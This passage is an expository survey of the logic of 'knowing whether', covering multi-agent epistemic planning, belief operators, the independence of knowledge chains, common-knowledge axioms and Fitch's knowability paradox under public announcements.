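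Adding secrecy to the second level of gossip makes the problem impossible. Suppose Ann must not know Bob's secret but must know that Carol has it. In this model, Ann can learn what Carol knows only in calls that also pass on the secrets, so she can't learn that Carol has Bob's secret without learning the secret too. Cooper and colleagues prove that no plan exists for three or more people, and the planner found none in the cases they tried, which had up to four people.

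These examples are small, but they involve private communication, which planners restricted to public actions can't handle. *Lightweight Parallel Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* extends the approach to plans in which several actions happen at once and minimises the number of steps. Its applications include agents teaching each other how to do a task.

### Adding "knows whether" to a knowledge base

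A knowledge base is a set of sentences that a program uses to answer queries. In a proper epistemic knowledge base, which Gerhard Lakemeyer and Yves Lespérance introduced in 2012, these sentences are all literals, including some about what an agent considers possible. In *'Knowing Whether' in Proper Epistemic Knowledge Bases*, Miller, Felli and colleagues (2016) keep these literals and add Kw to them. A proper epistemic knowledge base can be incomplete, so the program answers either "true" or "unknown", whereas a list of Kw atoms settles every atom.

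Miller and colleagues say that in their experience with real applications, the lack of "or" caused trouble only in cases of knowing whether. Their example is a search-and-rescue mission with two unmanned vehicles. Vehicle 1 has surveyed a series of points, so vehicle 2 records that vehicle 1 knows whether there is a survivor at point A. When vehicle 2 then detects a survivor there, it can infer that vehicle 1 knows about the survivor and has probably gone back to base to report without finishing the survey. Vehicle 2 should therefore survey the remaining points and leave the rescue to others. Without the record, it would have to reconstruct what vehicle 1 had done.

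The inference uses the equivalence K p = p ∧ Kw p, which can fail for belief. Miller and colleagues' logics also cover belief, and in that case vehicle 2's inference would be wrong if vehicle 1 had surveyed point A but missed the survivor.

One way to answer queries is to first compile the knowledge base into a form that makes its consequences explicit. This takes exponential time and space, but each query then takes only polynomial time. Adding Kw increases the time and space that compilation needs. If Ann knows whether p and knows whether q, she also knows whether both are true, whether only p is, whether only q is, and whether neither is. The number of such combinations grows exponentially with the number of Kw statements. Miller and colleagues note that a program can avoid this extra growth by splitting a query about "p and q" into separate queries about p and q.

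If the knowledge base is known to be consistent, the program can skip compilation. A query then takes polynomial time, roughly in proportion to the size of the knowledge base and the depth of nesting. Both methods can miss consequences that depend on combining several statements. Even with a compiled knowledge base, the program answers "unknown" to "if p is true, and q is true if p is, then q is true", although this is a logical truth.

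### No "and" or "or" inside the operator

Neither the atoms nor the extended literals can have "and" or "or" inside an operator. Losing "or" matters more than losing "and", which does little harm to statements with "knows that" because knowing that p and q is the same as knowing that p and knowing that q.

In the language of atoms, Ann is uncertain about particular atoms and considers every combination of their truth values possible. She therefore can't know that p or q is true unless she knows that p is true or knows that q is true. Cooper and colleagues defend this for knowledge from looking, since somebody who sees that one of two lamps is on also sees which one. It is less plausible for knowledge from testimony. In the muddy children puzzle, the father first announces that at least one of the children is muddy. The atoms can't record what the children learn from this, and Perrotin names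 the puzzle as one that her framework can't model.

Conditional knowledge raises the same difficulty. In another example from Miller and colleagues, Alice has applied for a promotion, and Bob sees an envelope that contains the decision. He knows that if she has opened it, she knows whether she got the promotion, and that otherwise she doesn't. Neither language can express this while Bob is unsure whether she has opened it. Once he sees her open it, both can express that he knows that she knows whether she got the promotion.

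Some literals contain a hidden "or". Suppose that Bob has applied for a job and that the firm has already phoned all the unsuccessful applicants. Ann knows this, but Bob doesn't know about the policy. Let p mean that he got the job. Ann knows that Bob doesn't know that p, because either he didn't get the job or nobody has told him yet. But she doesn't know whether he got it, or whether he knows whether he did. The literal K_a ¬K_b p is true, and it is equivalent to

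K_a(¬p ∨ ¬Kw_b p)

No combination of atoms can express this in standard epistemic logic. *When 'knowing whether' is better than 'knowing that'* describes the language of atoms as strictly more expressive than languages of literals. That is true only under the framework's treatment of "or", which would require Ann to know either that Bob didn't get the job or that he doesn't know whether he did. In standard epistemic logic, each language can express something that the other can't.

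### Adding belief

In the exam problem, Cooper and colleagues also had to stipulate that the teacher can't leave her office once she has seen the student read the exam. In their model, Kw_t Kw_s e means that she is currently in a position to see whether the student knows the topic. Without the stipulation, the atom would disappear when she left, and she would forget what she had seen.

A more natural description is that the teacher stops observing but keeps her belief. An atom for "has an opinion about p" isn't enough to represent this, because belief can be false, so the atom and p don't determine what the agent believes. Herzig counts six situations, since an agent may believe that p, believe that not-p, or have no opinion, whether p is true or false. Two independent atoms distinguish only four situations, while three distinguish eight.

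If the language distinguishes knowledge from belief as well, there are exactly eight situations. Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024), in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, therefore use p and two new operators. An agent has a true belief about p if the agent believes whichever of p and not-p is true. An agent has a mere belief about p if the agent has an opinion about p but doesn't know whether p. Writing TB and MB for these, the possible attitudes are:

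| Attitude | TB p | MB p |
|---|---|---|
| Knows whether p | true | false |
| Has a lucky belief about p | true | true |
| Has a false belief about p | false | true |
| Has no belief about p | false | false |

Like Kw, both operators hold for p exactly when they hold for not-p. Knowing whether p can now be defined from the two as having a true belief that isn't a mere belief.

Engesser and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known psychological test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Children under about four tend to say that Sally will look for it in the box, because they don't take account of her false belief.

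Let p mean that the marble is in the basket. At first TB p is true of Sally and MB p is false, because she can see the marble. When she leaves, MB p becomes true, and she has a lucky belief. When Anne moves the marble, p becomes false, and so does TB p. Sally now has a false belief, which must be that the marble is in the basket, since p is false. If she comes back and looks in the box, TB p becomes true and MB p becomes false, so she knows where the marble is.

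The last step is difficult for many approaches based on dynamic epistemic logic. When Sally looks, she rules out every world she had considered possible, so the standard models leave her with none. Engesser and colleagues need to change only two atoms to model this step.

But their atoms need more updating than a direct record of her beliefs would. "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket" stays true when Anne moves the marble, whereas TB p changes. The planner therefore needs a rule that whenever p changes, TB p changes for everybody who has a mere belief about p. Similar rules apply to beliefs about beliefs. In one variant, Sally secretly watches through a window as Anne moves the marble. Sally then knows where it is, but Anne wrongly thinks that Sally has a false belief. To keep the rules manageable, Engesser and colleagues allow beliefs about beliefs but no deeper nesting. Deciding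 whether a plan exists is still PSPACE-complete.

Their language can't express that Anne knows that Sally doesn't see the marble but doesn't know what Sally believes about it. Sally doesn't see the marble if she has a mere belief about p or lacks a true belief about p, so what Anne knows again contains an "or". Anne can know that Sally has a mere belief without knowing whether it is true. But if Anne also doesn't know whether Sally has any belief at all, no combination of atoms can express the situation.

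Other recent work starts from what agents have seen but does not use these two operators. Hu (2025) models belief this way in *Seen Is Believing*, and *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) extends the approach to groups. It shows that agents who remember what they have seen can form a common belief about something that was never common knowledge among them.

*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2025) returns to dynamic epistemic logic, where "or" can appear inside an operator, and limits the depth of the planner's reasoning instead. The algorithm starts with a low limit on how deeply statements about knowledge can be nested, and gradually raises it until it finds a plan.

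## Why are statements about each other's knowledge simpler with "whether"?

Chains of "knows whether", such as Kw_a p and Kw_b Kw_a p, are logically independent as long as no agent appears twice in a row, so every combination of their truth values is possible. A planner can therefore treat each chain as a separate true-or-false variable. Hart and colleagues proved this independence for two agents in 1996, while working on a question from game theory about how many different states of knowledge two agents can be in about a single fact.

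For one agent there are four possibilities, because the fact is either true or false, and the agent either knows whether it is true or doesn't. In S5 she always knows whether she knows, so asking about that adds no further possibilities. With two agents, each can also know or not know what the other knows, what the other knows about that, and so on.

Hart and colleagues count two states as different if some finite sentence is true in one and false in the other. The sentences may contain the fact p, "and", "or", "not" and "knows that" for either agent. All these sentences fit in one infinite numbered list. Each sentence on the list is either true or false in a given state, so there can't be more states than infinite sequences of "true" and "false". Mathematicians call the number of such sequences the continuum, which is also the number of points on a line and is larger than the number of whole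 numbers.

Two agents can be in this many states. The game theorist Robert Aumann had already proved this in unpublished but widely circulated lecture notes from 1989, though his construction was complicated. The result matters to economists, who often assume that agents know the model that describes their knowledge. There are only as many finite names as whole numbers, so most states in a model with a continuum of states have no name. Hart and colleagues conclude that "knowing" such a model can't mean being able to talk about every state in it.

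### A phone call from Godot

We could use "knows that" to construct a continuum of states if each list built in the following way described a possible state. We start with a true fact p. Adam either knows that p or doesn't. Whichever is the case, Eve either knows that it is the case or doesn't, and whichever of these is the case, Adam either knows that or doesn't. Each step doubles the number of lists, so if we never stop, we get a continuum of infinite lists.

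But some of the lists are contradictory. In a story by Hart and colleagues, Adam and Eve are waiting for a phone call from Godot. When Godot phones, only Adam is at home. Adam leaves a message about the call on Eve's answering machine, but she doesn't check it, and he doesn't know that she hasn't. Then a Mr Beckett, who knows all this, tells Eve that Adam doesn't know that she doesn't know that he knows about the call.

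Let p mean that Godot has phoned. The story seems to make all of these statements true:

1. p
2. K_a p
3. ¬K_e K_a p
4. ¬K_a ¬K_e K_a p
5. K_e ¬K_a ¬K_e K_a p

Statement 3 was true until Mr Beckett spoke, but it can't be true afterwards. Eve can reason that if Adam hadn't heard from Godot, he would have been sure that she didn't know that he had. Mr Beckett has told her that Adam isn't sure of this. So Adam must have heard from Godot, and now she knows it.

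The proof follows her reasoning. Suppose that Adam doesn't know that p. In S5, he knows that he doesn't know. Since nobody can know a falsehood, he can infer that Eve doesn't know that he knows:

¬K_a p → K_a ¬K_e K_a p

This is equivalent to

¬K_a ¬K_e K_a p → K_a p

This implication holds in every world of every S5 model, so Eve knows it too. If she knows that the left side is true, she therefore knows that the right side is true:

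K_e ¬K_a ¬K_e K_a p → K_e K_a p

Statement 5 is the left side of this formula, and statement 3 is the negation of the right side, so the two can't both be true.

The proof uses the disputed assumption that people who don't know something always know that they don't. If Adam could fail to notice his own ignorance, he might not know that p and still be unable to rule out that Eve knows that he knows it. All five statements could then be true together.

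No shorter list of this kind is contradictory in S5, so the problem is easy to miss. Longer lists can also be contradictory, so the simple doubling argument doesn't prove that there is a continuum of states. Hart and colleagues didn't know whether the consistent lists alone form a continuum, and thought it would be hard to prove either way. Nobody seems to have published an answer since.

### The same list with "whether"

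Suppose we replace every "knows that" in the list with "knows whether". Knowing whether φ is the same as knowing whether not-φ, so we can also drop every "not" that comes after a Kw:

1. p
2. Kw_a p
3. ¬Kw_e Kw_a p
4. ¬Kw_a Kw_e Kw_a p
5. Kw_e Kw_a Kw_e Kw_a p

These five statements can all be true. Mr Beckett would now be telling Eve that Adam doesn't know whether she knows whether he knows whether Godot has phoned. This is harder to say than the original message, but it gives her no clue about whether Adam knows. He may have heard from Godot or still be wondering whether Godot has phoned, and in either case he may be unsure whether Eve has found out which.

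In the original version, if Adam did not know that p, Eve could not know that he knew it, because K_e K_a p entails K_a p, which in turn entails p. A chain of "knows that" always entails the shorter chains formed by removing operators from its front, and agents can use these entailments to work out facts about each other. By contrast, Kw_e Kw_a p entails neither Kw_a p nor its negation, because Eve can know whether Adam knows both when he does and when he doesn't.

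### Two rows of digits

To prove that every such list is possible, Hart and colleagues build one model that contains a state for each combination. A state consists of two infinite rows of 0s and 1s, one for Adam and one for Eve. The rows must begin with the same digit, which is 1 if p is true and 0 if p is false. The aim is for the digits to have these meanings:

| Position | Adam's digit is 1 when | Eve's digit is 1 when |
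|---|---|---|
| 0 | p | p |
| 1 | Kw_a p | Kw_e p |
| 2 | Kw_a Kw_e p | Kw_e Kw_a p |
| 3 | Kw_a Kw_e Kw_a p | Kw_e Kw_a Kw_e p |

The table continues this way forever. We can't stipulate that the digits have these meanings, because what agents know in a possible-worlds model depends on which worlds they can tell apart. Hart and colleagues therefore had to find a rule for telling states apart that makes the table correct.

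Under their rule, Adam can see all his own digits from position 1 onwards. Wherever one of these is 1, he can also see Eve's digit one position earlier. He can't see anything else, so he can't tell apart two states that agree on everything he sees. The rule for Eve is the same with the rows exchanged.

The key lemma is that the table is then correct at every position. Consider Adam's digit at some position k, where k is at least 1. If this digit is 1, he sees Eve's digit at position k − 1 and so knows whether it is 1. If his digit is 0, we can change Eve's digit at position k − 1 and leave the others alone. He can't tell the new state from the old one, so he doesn't know whether her digit is 1. (If k is 1, the digit to change is the one for p, which stands at the start of both rows. Adam sees neither copy of it.)

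Adam's digit at position k is therefore 1 exactly when he knows whether Eve's digit at position k − 1 is 1, and the same is true with the names exchanged. The rest of the table follows one position at a time. The digits at position 0 stand for p, so Adam's digit at position 1 stands for Kw_a p, Eve's digit at position 2 stands for Kw_e Kw_a p, and so on.

To make the five "whether" statements true, we need a 1 for p, a 1 at Adam's position 1, a 0 at Eve's position 2, a 0 at Adam's position 3 and a 1 at Eve's position 4. The other digits can be anything. In this state Eve can see Adam's digit at position 3 but not the one at position 1. So she knows that he doesn't know whether she knows whether he knows about the call, but she doesn't know whether he knows about it.

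Any other list works the same way, because each statement concerns a different digit. Chains of at most one operator leave three digits to choose, which gives eight combinations. Chains of up to two operators give 32 combinations, and chains of up to three give 128. The full model has a continuum of states. Two different states differ in at least one digit, and each digit corresponds to a finite sentence, so no two states agree on all finite sentences.

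As Wang points out, the construction relies on the equivalence of Kw φ and Kw ¬φ. Whether Adam sees Eve's digit doesn't depend on what the digit is. If his own digit recorded whether he knew that hers was 1, it would have to be 0 whenever hers was 0, and we could no longer choose the two digits independently.

Since each operator can be defined in terms of the other, anyone who prefers K can translate the whole proof, but the formulas become much longer. Hart and colleagues had this proof in mind when they called the choice of operator a matter of convenience.

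The chains don't express everything that Adam might know. Suppose he knows neither whether Godot has phoned nor whether Eve knows whether Godot has. He might still know that if Godot has phoned, Eve knows it, perhaps because Godot promised to phone her first. A full list of which chains are true and which are false need not show this. Such differences can't increase the total number of distinguishable states, because finite sentences can distinguish at most a continuum of them.

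### Degrees of belief

A similar result holds for people who are only fairly confident. Zhou (2014) defines an operator for "strongly believing whether" in *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces*. With a threshold of 90%, for example, Eve strongly believes whether Godot has phoned if she gives at least 90% probability to one of the two answers.

Zhou shows that the proof by Hart and colleagues carries over exactly when the threshold is above 50%. The probabilities of p and not-p add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. With a threshold of 50% or less, everybody would therefore strongly believe whether p for every p, and all the digits after position 0 would have to be 1.

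One agent's beliefs remain much simpler than two agents'. Suppose there is a single fact p and the language includes only the probabilities 0, ½ and 1. The agent's probability for p can be 0, between 0 and ½, ½, between ½ and 1, or 1. Since p can be true or false, there are ten states. With two agents, there is again a continuum of states.

If the threshold is 100%, strong belief is certainty, and people can be certain of something false. The chains are therefore independent even without the assumption that knowledge is factive.

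All these results concern only differences that a finite sentence can express. If we allow infinitely long descriptions of what agents know, no single model covers every possibility. Heifetz and Samet (1998) prove this in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*, showing that there is no universal model of knowledge, meaning one into which we could map every other. A universal model does exist for probabilistic belief.

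### Common knowledge

Common knowledge is the most familiar notion that takes infinitely many sentences to spell out. It requires everybody to know something, everybody to know that everybody knows it, and so on. In a possible-worlds model, we start at the actual world and follow the arrows of any agents in the group, in any order and for any number of steps. A proposition is common knowledge if it is true in every world we can reach this way.

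Let Eφ mean that everybody in the group knows that φ, and let Cφ mean that φ is common knowledge. The planner's operator CKw, for common knowledge whether, then has a simple definition:

CKw φ = Cφ ∨ C¬φ

*Commonly Knowing Whether* (Fan, Grossi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which you see two people chatting beside a window, but you can't see out of it. You know that they have common knowledge whether it is sunny, but you don't know that they have common knowledge that it is sunny, because it may be raining.

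In the model with two rows of digits, Adam and Eve have common knowledge whether p when every digit from position 1 onwards is 1. Each then sees the other's whole row and can rule out every state except the actual one.

The same connection holds in any model where knowledge is factive. Suppose that every chain of "knows whether" is true at the actual world, including chains such as Kw_e p and Kw_a Kw_e p. Adam knows whether Eve knows whether p, and she does, so he knows that she does. Kw_e p is therefore true in every world he considers possible. The same argument applies to every longer chain, so all the chains are true in those worlds too. Repeating the argument shows that they are true in every world we can reach by following Adam's and Eve's arrows, so both of them know whether p in all of these worlds. Since each person's possibilities include the world they are in, p keeps the same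 truth value along every arrow. Adam and Eve therefore have common knowledge whether p.

No finite number of chains would be enough. Because the chains are independent, the first million digits in each row can all be 1 and the next can be 0.

### An axiom about everybody knowing whether

A proof system for common knowledge needs some way to get from finitely many assumptions to a conclusion about infinitely many levels. The usual solution is the induction axiom:

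C(φ → Eφ) → (φ → Cφ)

Suppose it is common knowledge that if φ is true, everybody knows that φ. Then, if φ is true, it is common knowledge. If φ is true at the actual world, everybody knows it, so φ is true in every world one step away. The assumption holds in those worlds too, so everybody knows that φ there, and φ is true in every world two steps away. The same argument extends to any number of steps, which makes φ common knowledge.

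Herzig and Perrotin, in *On the axiomatisation of common knowledge*, find this axiom hard to interpret as a principle about knowledge. Induction is natural in logics of time, where moments follow one another like whole numbers, but people who share information don't seem to reason in this way. Textbooks often explain the axiom with extra notions, such as φ being "public" or "evident", that are not part of the formal language. Herzig and Perrotin propose to replace it with

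C(Eφ ∨ E¬φ) → (Cφ ∨ C¬φ)

If a group has common knowledge that all its members know whether φ, the group also has common knowledge whether φ. For example, if two people at a window have common knowledge that they can both see whether it is sunny, they also have common knowledge whether it is sunny.

If knowledge is factive, everybody knows the same answer (Eφ ∨ E¬φ) exactly when each person knows an answer. If Ann knew that φ and Bob knew that not-φ, one of them would know a falsehood, which is impossible.

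The word "everybody" is essential to the new axiom. Baltag and Smets (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge*, describe a closed box that contains a penny and a quarter. Alice learns which side of the penny is up, Bob learns which side of the quarter is up, and Charles learns whether the two coins match. It is common knowledge among the three who has learned what, and therefore that Alice knows whether the penny shows heads. But Bob and Charles don't know whether it does. If somebody openly showed them the penny as well, it would be common knowledge that everybody knew whether it showed heads, and the axiom would apply.

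### Why the two axioms are equivalent

The new axiom follows from the old one as long as knowledge is factive. Assume it is common knowledge that everybody knows whether φ. If φ is true, nobody can know that not-φ, so everybody must know that φ. It is therefore common knowledge that if φ is true, everybody knows that φ. By the induction axiom, if φ is true, then φ is common knowledge. The same argument works for not-φ. Since either φ or not-φ is true, it is common knowledge whether φ.

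The proof in the other direction requires S5. We now assume only C(φ → Eφ), which means it is common knowledge that if φ is true, everybody knows that φ. To apply the new axiom, we also have to cover the case where φ is false.

Suppose φ is false in some world we can reach, and that in this world Bob considers a second world possible, where φ is true. In the second world everybody knows that φ, including Bob. But arrows in S5 run in both directions, so in the second world Bob must consider the first world possible, which contradicts his knowing that φ. Bob therefore knows in the first world that φ is false, and by the same argument so does everybody else. So it is common knowledge that everybody knows whether φ. By the new axiom it is common knowledge whether φ, so if φ is true, it is common knowledge that φ.

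This second proof fails if arrows can run in only one direction. Suppose φ is false at v and true at w, and Bob considers both worlds possible at v but only w possible at w. If he is the only agent, φ → Eφ is true in both worlds. But at v, φ is false and he doesn't know that it is. Herzig and Perrotin conjecture, without proof, that the new axiom is too weak to replace the old one if we assume only that knowledge is factive.

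For S5, they also give axioms for a language in which all the operators mean "whether". Fan, Wang and van Ditmarsch had left this as an open problem for common knowledge. If EKw φ means that everybody knows whether φ, a single equivalence replaces the induction axiom:

CKw φ = EKw φ ∧ CKw EKw φ

It is common knowledge whether φ (CKw φ) exactly when everybody knows whether φ (EKw φ) and it is common knowledge whether everybody knows whether φ (CKw EKw φ). The first condition is needed because the second can hold without it. For example, before anybody looks under a cup, it may be common knowledge that not everybody knows whether there is a coin there. If φ is "there is a coin under the cup", CKw EKw φ is then true, although nobody knows whether φ.

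### Why the new axiom fails for belief

Suppose a friend phones Ann and Bob on a bad line to tell them whether a talk is on. Ann hears that it is on, and Bob hears that it is off. Each assumes the other heard the same thing. Herzig and Perrotin use a misunderstanding like this to show that their axiom doesn't hold for belief.

Let p mean that the talk is on. We can model the situation with three worlds, where w is the actual one, p is true at u, and p is false at v:

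| World | Worlds Ann considers possible | Worlds Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| w | u | v |
| u | u | u |
| v | v | v |

At w, Ann believes that p and Bob believes that not-p, but both are certain that they agree. At u they both believe that p, and at v they both believe that not-p.

Something is common belief at w if it is true in every world reachable from w by one or more arrows. Here those worlds are u and v. Ann and Bob agree about p in both worlds, so it is common belief that they agree. But p is true at u and false at v, so neither p nor not-p is common belief.

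This couldn't happen with knowledge, because each agent would have to consider w possible at w. Ann considers possible only worlds where p is true, and Bob only worlds where p is false, so they can't both consider w possible.

The usual induction axiom is easier to adapt. In its original form it also fails for Ann and Bob if the talk is in fact on. In that case p is true at w, and it is common belief that if p is true, they both believe it, but p isn't common belief. Herzig and Perrotin mention a variant for logics without factivity, whose conclusion is that if everybody believes that φ, then φ is common belief. Since Bob doesn't believe that the talk is on, the example isn't a counterexample to this variant. The induction now starts one step away from the actual world, and the argument works as before.

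### Five definitions of "commonly knowing whether"

So far, commonly knowing whether φ has meant having common knowledge that φ or common knowledge that not-φ. Fan and colleagues compare this definition with four others. Two of these depend on what "everybody knows whether" means, so each has two versions. One version requires everybody to have the same answer, while the other only requires everybody to have an answer.

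Several of the definitions give different results when applied to Ann and Bob's misunderstanding. The last column of the table applies each definition to their beliefs about the talk at w. Fan and colleagues always include the actual world when they define common knowledge, and the table follows this convention.

| Definition of "the group commonly knows whether φ" | Ann and Bob |
|---|---|
| It is common knowledge that φ, or common knowledge that not-φ | false |
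| It is common knowledge that everybody has the same answer | false |
| It is common knowledge that everybody has an answer | true |
| Everybody knows whether φ, everybody knows whether everybody knows whether φ, and so on (same answer at each level) | false |
| As above, but everybody only needs an answer at each level | true |
| For each member, it is common knowledge that they know whether φ, or common knowledge that they don't | true |
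| Every chain such as Kw_a φ, Kw_b Kw_a φ or Kw_a Kw_b Kw_a φ is true | true |

Ann and Bob each consider only one world possible at every point, so each has an opinion about everything, including the other's opinions. This makes every chain true, even though they disagree about the talk.

Common knowledge that φ or that not-φ is the strongest of these conditions and implies all the others in every model. Without factivity, the last four conditions in the table are independent of one another if there are at least two agents, so even "everybody knows whether everybody knows whether" and the condition on chains of individual agents don't imply each other. Fan and colleagues report that the same implications hold and fail in the standard logic of belief.

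Fan and colleagues find that all but one of the definitions are equivalent in every model where knowledge is factive, including every S5 model. In these models, agents who know whether φ must have the same answer, since the actual world is among everybody's possibilities. The exception is the definition that requires, for each member, either common knowledge that they know whether φ or common knowledge that they don't. Two people who sit down in front of an upturned cup, neither having looked under it, meet this condition because it is common knowledge that neither knows whether there is a coin under it.

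## Can we always get to know whether a proposition is true?

In *Counterfactual knowability revisited*, Schlöder (2019) describes eating a bowl of muesli without counting the oats. There was an exact number of oats in the bowl, but nobody will ever know it. Still, somebody could have counted them, and in that sense the number was knowable.

Several philosophical theories imply that every truth is knowable in some such sense. The philosopher Michael Dummett, for example, defended the view that any truth is verifiable. If ◇ means "it is possible that" and K means "somebody at some time knows that", the principle is

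p → ◇K p

for every proposition p. In 1963 Frederic Fitch published a short argument that seems to refute it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), Fitch got the argument from an anonymous referee in 1945. Sixty years later, researchers discovered that the referee was the logician Alonzo Church.

### Fitch's argument

Let p be the truth about how many oats were in the bowl. Since nobody ever knows it, the following sentence is also true:

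p ∧ ¬K p

In words, p, and nobody ever knows that p. Fitch's argument applies the principle to this sentence:

1. If every truth is knowable, somebody could know that p ∧ ¬K p.
2. Anyone who knew this would know both halves, so K p and K ¬K p would both be true.
3. Nobody can know a falsehood, so K ¬K p implies ¬K p.
4. K p and ¬K p would then both be true, which is impossible. So nobody could know that p ∧ ¬K p.

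Steps 1 and 4 contradict each other. Anyone who holds that every truth is knowable must therefore deny that there are truths like the one about the oats, and conclude that each truth is known by somebody at some time.

Timothy Williamson calls this an embarrassment for certain theories, not a paradox. Other philosophers find it puzzling that such a simple proof could erase the difference between saying that we can know every truth and saying that we do.

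We can resist the conclusion by adopting intuitionistic logic, in which two negations don't always cancel out. An intuitionist can accept that no truth is forever unknown without accepting that somebody knows every truth. But Percival pointed out in 1990 that a problem about "whether" remains. If no truth is forever unknown, then any proposition that nobody ever knows is false. Suppose nobody ever knows whether the bowl contained exactly 800 oats. Then nobody ever knows that it did, and nobody ever knows that it didn't, so both propositions are false, which is a contradiction. To avoid it, intuitionists have to deny that there is a yes-or-no question that nobody ever answers. They can still say that not every yes-or-no question gets answered, which is a weaker claim in their logic, but it is hard to see why we should settle for the weaker claim.

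### An announcement for every sentence

Classical logicians can also ask the question in terms of "knowing whether". For every sentence φ, could an agent come to know either that φ is true or that it is false?

The answer depends on what "can" means. In 2004 Johan van Benthem suggested reading "knowable" as "known after an announcement". *‘Knowable’ as ‘known after an announcement’* (Balbiani, Baltag and colleagues, 2008) turned this suggestion into a logic in which ◇φ means that φ is true after some truthful public announcement. An announcement deletes the worlds where the announced statement is false. It may describe plain facts and what agents know, but it can't contain ◇, because that would make the definition circular. K_i φ now means that a particular agent i knows that φ at a particular moment.

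If p is a plain fact, such as that it is raining, ◇Kw_i p is always true. If it is raining, somebody can announce that it is, and if it isn't, somebody can announce that it isn't. Balbiani and colleagues show that no single announcement works in every situation, because it would have to be true in every situation, and such a statement gives nobody any information.

Van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Iliev (2012), in *Everything is Knowable*, prove that the same holds for every sentence, including sentences about what people know. At every world of every S5 model, for every agent i and sentence φ,

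◇(K_i φ ∨ K_i ¬φ)

is true. In other words, some truthful announcement would let i know whether φ. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Logics for Knowability*, give a version of the proof that has three steps.

The sentence φ contains only finitely many variables, so we can announce, for each one, whether it is true at the actual world. If φ is "Bob knows that the bridge is open and the ferry is running", the announcement might be "The bridge is open and the ferry is not running". This announcement deletes every world that differs from the actual one on either point.

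**The remaining worlds agree about φ.** They agree about each variable in φ, and we can build φ up from its variables one piece at a time. If the worlds agree about two sentences, they also agree about the negation of each and about the two joined by "and". If they agree about ψ, they also agree about "Bob knows that ψ". When ψ is true in all the remaining worlds, Bob knows it in all of them, and when ψ is false in all of them, he knows it in none, because nobody can know a falsehood. Sentences about further announcements work similarly, so the worlds agree about φ.

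The agent i then knows whether φ is true. If φ is true in all the remaining worlds, i knows that φ, and if φ is false in all of them, i knows that not-φ.

The proof works for any agent i. Everybody learns whether φ from the same announcement, and since φ has the same truth value in all the remaining worlds, it becomes common knowledge whether φ.

The announcement has to be true, but no agent in the model has to know it beforehand. In the card puzzle, Alice couldn't name Eve's card because the players could announce only what they knew. The theorem instead concerns what a well-informed outsider could tell the agents, which may be more than they could work out by talking to each other.

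### Telling Alice about the rain

Suppose Alice is in a windowless office and doesn't know whether it is raining. Let p mean that it is raining, and let F be Fitch's sentence for Alice:

F = p ∧ ¬K_a p

Since F has only one variable, the proof tells us to announce whether it is raining.

| Weather | F before | Announcement | F after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raining | true | "It is raining" | false |
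| Dry | false | "It is not raining" | false |

In both cases, Alice ends up knowing that F is false, so she knows whether F, as the theorem guarantees. But if it is raining, F was true until the announcement, and it became false because Alice learned about the rain.

Liu and colleagues prove that no announcement can ever let an agent know a sentence of the form "φ, and this agent doesn't know that φ". So F, "it is raining and Alice doesn't know that it is", is unknowable for Alice, but Bob may know it all along if he has a window and knows that Alice doesn't.

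Announcing F would have the same effect as announcing that it is raining. Logicians call a sentence successful if announcing it always leaves it true. An agent may still be able to come to know an unsuccessful sentence through a different announcement. Let G be "Either F is true, or Alice knows that it is both raining and windy", and suppose that it is raining and windy but Alice knows neither. If G is announced, Alice learns only that it is raining, which makes G false. Announcing "It is raining and windy" makes the second half of G true, and Alice then knows that G is true.

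F can't be rescued in this way, and it is typical of the sentences that can't. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, considers sentences that a given agent cannot know in any S5 model. Each is equivalent to a sentence of Fitch's form, because if the truth of φ always rules out knowing φ, then φ is equivalent to "φ and the agent doesn't know that φ". Yamada also shows that, with a single agent, announcing such a sentence enough times always makes it false.

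### Is this cheating?

Liu and colleagues complain that "some kind of cheating is involved" in calling everything knowable. Someone told that F is knowable for Alice would expect her to be able to find out that F is true, but she can't.

The equivalence K φ = φ ∧ Kw φ holds at any one moment, but the theorem concerns two moments. If φ is true now and Alice later knows whether φ, she will know that φ only if φ is still true then. Announcements don't change plain facts such as the weather, so by the theorem, a sentence without knowledge operators is true exactly when some announcement would let Alice know that it is true. But announcements do change what people know, so they can change the truth value of a sentence about knowledge.

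In *Everything is Knowable*, van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Iliev acknowledge that, in their result, the agent learns whether the sentence is true after the announcement, not whether it was true before. They accept that this limits the philosophical relevance of reading "knowable" as "known after an announcement".

The drawback can be greater than F suggests. Suppose Alice wants to know whether Bob knows whether it is raining. Following the proof, we would announce the weather to everybody. Alice then knows that Bob knows, but only because he has just heard the announcement, and she still can't tell whether he knew beforehand. If he did, announcing that he knew would have been more helpful.

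A related problem is that falsehoods can count as knowable. If it is raining and Alice doesn't know it, "Alice knows that it is raining" is false, but an announcement could make that sentence true and let her know that it is true. Heylen and Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Concepts of Knowability*, argue that for many purposes we need a notion of knowability that applies only to truths. They repeat a dialogue in which one person worries about being discovered having an affair, and the other objects that the first person isn't having one.

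The complaint about cheating is therefore fair against the slogan that everything is knowable, but less convincing against the theorem itself. When Alice hears about the rain, she does come to know whether F is true, although the answer has changed from yes to no.

Part of the problem disappears if the language has a past tense. Wesley Holliday has proposed that a sentence is knowable if, after some announcement, the agent can know that it was true before the announcement. After hearing that it is raining, Alice can know that a moment ago it was raining and she didn't know it. This works generally for sentences about facts and current knowledge. If the sentence is true, announcing it leaves the listener with only worlds where it was true. If it is false, announcing its negation leaves only worlds where it was false. The listener can therefore always learn whether the sentence was true.

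But a past tense doesn't help with the oats. The original version of Fitch's sentence states that nobody ever knows how many there were. Nobody can later discover that the sentence is true, because they would then know the number. To make this sentence knowable, we have to consider what people could have known if things had gone differently.

### Knowing what is actually true

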